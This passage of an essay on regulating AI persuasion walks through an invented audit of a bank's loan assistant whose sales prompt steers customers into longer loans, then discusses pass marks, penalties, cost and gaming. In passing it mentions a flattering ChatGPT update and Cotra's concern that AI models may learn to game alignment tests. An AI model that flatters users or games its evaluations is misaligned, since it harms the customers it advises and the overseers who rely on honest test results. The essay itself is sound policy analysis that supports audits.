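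These powers also cover only the model, not the sales instructions a bank adds to it. National authorities generally enforce the manipulation ban against companies like the bank. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is higher, at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### One audit from start to finish

The following audit is an illustration. The bank, the auditor and all the results are invented, but researchers have published versions of each method.

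**Scope.** The audit begins with a claim to test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants its assessors to examine "safety claims", specific assertions that name the risks and conditions they cover. The bank claims that its loan assistant does not push customers into longer car loans than they need. The auditor measures this by counting people who choose a six-year loan even though they can afford the three-year one and want to pay as little interest as possible.

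She chooses this harm because it is common and costs about €1,500 on a €10,000 loan. She also plans to look for pressure on customers already in debt. Before collecting any data, she publishes her plan and the pass mark set by the regulator. The bank passes if its sales instructions raise the share of customers who make this mistake by less than 2 percentage points.

The bank gives the auditor every version of the system prompt from the past year, the real loan terms and a copy of the assistant with instructions she can change. She also opens ten ordinary customer accounts, without telling the bank which ones, to check that customers get the same assistant that she was given. She finds an instruction in the prompt to lead with the monthly cost and recommend the longest loan available.

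She runs automated conversations with 500 simulated borrowers, once with that instruction and once without it. Manipulative cues appear in 11% of replies with the instruction and 4% without it. The assistant mentions the total interest in 35% of conversations with the instruction and 90% without it. Two people check a sample of the grades by hand.

In the human trial, the auditor recruits 16,000 adults and gives them an imaginary budget that covers the three-year repayments. They earn a small bonus for choosing the cheapest loan they can afford, and nobody takes out a real one. Half talk to the bank's assistant and half to the same assistant without the sales instruction. With the instruction, 16% choose the six-year loan, compared with 12% without it. The difference is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 5.1, so the assistant fails.

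**Live monitoring.** The trial might exaggerate the effect because the money was imaginary, so the bank removes the instruction for a random half of its real customers for three months. Among the 60,000 customers who say they can afford the three-year loan, 21% of those with the original assistant choose the six-year loan, compared with 18% of those without the instruction. If the bank has 240,000 such customers a year, the instruction leads about 7,200 of them to take the longer loan. If each borrows €10,000, they pay almost €11 million in extra interest in total.

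The auditor publishes the claim, the pass mark, the offending instruction, the results with their margins of error, and who paid for the work. She also lists anything the bank refused to provide or asked her to redact. The bank deletes the instruction and tells the assistant to state the total interest on every loan. In a repeat trial, 12.5% of people choose the six-year loan with the new assistant and 12% with the neutral version. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, so the assistant passes.

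### Where to set the pass mark

The first version of the assistant could have passed under a different standard, such as a comparison with the bank's human advisers. If 20% of the people they advised had chosen the six-year loan, the assistant's 16% would look good. But that standard would allow the assistant to be almost as pushy as the advisers.

A regulator could instead compare the assistant with its previous version. This is a good way to catch sudden changes, such as ChatGPT's flattering update, but it can miss slow ones. If the test allowed each year's version to be one percentage point worse than the last, the share of people choosing the wrong loan could rise from 15% to 20% in five years without any version failing.

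A fixed limit avoids both problems and is easier to enforce. However, somebody has to choose the number, and the right number depends on how many people use the product:

*limit = acceptable yearly harm ÷ (customers per year × cost per mistake)*

If the regulator tolerated €1 million of harm a year from this bank, the limit would be about 0.3 percentage points. Showing that the assistant met this limit would take more than 200,000 people per group. The bank does not have that many suitable customers in a year, so the regulator would have to accept a looser limit or combine several years of live data.

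The rule should also put the burden of proof on the company, by passing the bank's assistant only if the whole confidence interval is below the limit. If an assistant failed only when the auditor could prove an effect, the bank could pass by paying for a tiny trial. With 200 people in each group, the interval around the same 4-point difference would run from about −3 to 11, which includes zero. With 8,000 people per group and a 2-point limit, an assistant whose sales instructions had no effect would pass about 97% of the time.

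None of this works for political questions, which have no agreed right answer. For those, requiring companies to publish the effect would be better than setting a pass mark.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. The paper is about the risk of losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. The science of influence is further along because researchers can already measure what people choose. But it cannot yet support a single limit across all products, so regulators should begin with limits for narrow products such as loans.

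### What failure could lead to

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. The regulator should therefore announce the consequences of failure before the audit starts. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists corrective action, design changes and restrictions on how people use the system as responses to unacceptable manipulation. A regulator could add public disclosure, fines and withdrawal of the system.

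Disclosure is enough when the effect is small or disputed. Redesign suits the loan assistant, because the auditor knows which instruction caused the problem. If the assistant harmed only people already in debt, the regulator could bar it from advising them and leave it available to everyone else.

If regulators fine a company for every problem it finds, it will stop looking. Regulators should mainly fine companies that refuse access, mislead the auditor or fail to fix a known problem. A company that reports a problem and fixes it quickly should usually avoid a fine, though it may still have to compensate its customers.

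Withdrawal is appropriate when serious harm is likely and the company cannot fix the product quickly. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025, is a milder alternative. A companion app would be harder to withdraw than a loan assistant, because its most dependent users might be the most distressed by losing it. The regulator could close the app to new users first and give existing ones time and support to leave.

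OpenAI's principles for outside assessors would give developers time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a manipulative sales assistant, because customers will keep signing contracts in the meantime. The bank should at least have to switch off the offending instruction while it writes a better one.

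### Gaming, cost and paperwork

Companies may tune their products to pass the test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Tests on ordinary roads helped to expose the deception in 2015. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught AI models to game tests of alignment.

Unannounced customer accounts and live experiments, like road tests, are harder to game because the auditor observes what ordinary customers receive and choose. But the bank could still switch from promoting six-year loans to promoting expensive insurance, so the auditor should sometimes change the harm she looks for.

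**Cost** is a stronger objection. At the £12 an hour (about €14) that Kirk's team paid, 16,000 people spending 15 minutes each would cost about €56,000, before recruitment fees and the auditor's own time. A large bank can easily afford this, but a lender with 3,000 customers would need the same number of participants and face the same bill. If 20 small lenders bought the same assistant from one supplier, they could share a trial for €2,800 each, and each would pay separately only to have its own instructions checked.

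Regulators could also exempt small companies from trials and require only the automated tests. But they should not exempt every small company, because a companion app with 10,000 lonely users could do more damage than a shopping assistant with a million.

Audits could also turn into paperwork. Prégent and Grinbaum, who provide an ethics checklist, acknowledge the criticism that people may think they have complied once they have answered every question. They intend theirs as a starting point for discussion. An influence audit could easily fail in the same way if the auditor just ticks a box to confirm that the bank "has considered the risk of manipulation". To prevent this, the law should require the report to state how many people changed their choice and what baseline that number is compared with. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly says that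 repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

The remaining objection is that an audit may examine the wrong company. METR's staff could spend a year inside Anthropic without seeing the instructions a bank gives Claude for selling its products. Harm can also come from the model and the instructions together, in which case each company may blame the other.

An auditor can often tell whether the model or the instructions caused an effect by changing one at a time. In the loan audit, the assistant almost stopped steering people towards the longer loan when the bank changed its instructions, so the bank was responsible. If the steering had continued under neutral instructions, the auditor could have run the same instructions on another developer's model. A large difference between the models would be a reason to investigate the first developer.

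Both the developer and the deployer should therefore have duties. Developers could give their business customers the results of tests run under typical commercial instructions. Deployers could record every change to their prompts and pay for a new human trial if the results of automated tests changed sharply. Otherwise, the bank could restore its sales instruction as soon as the audit ended.
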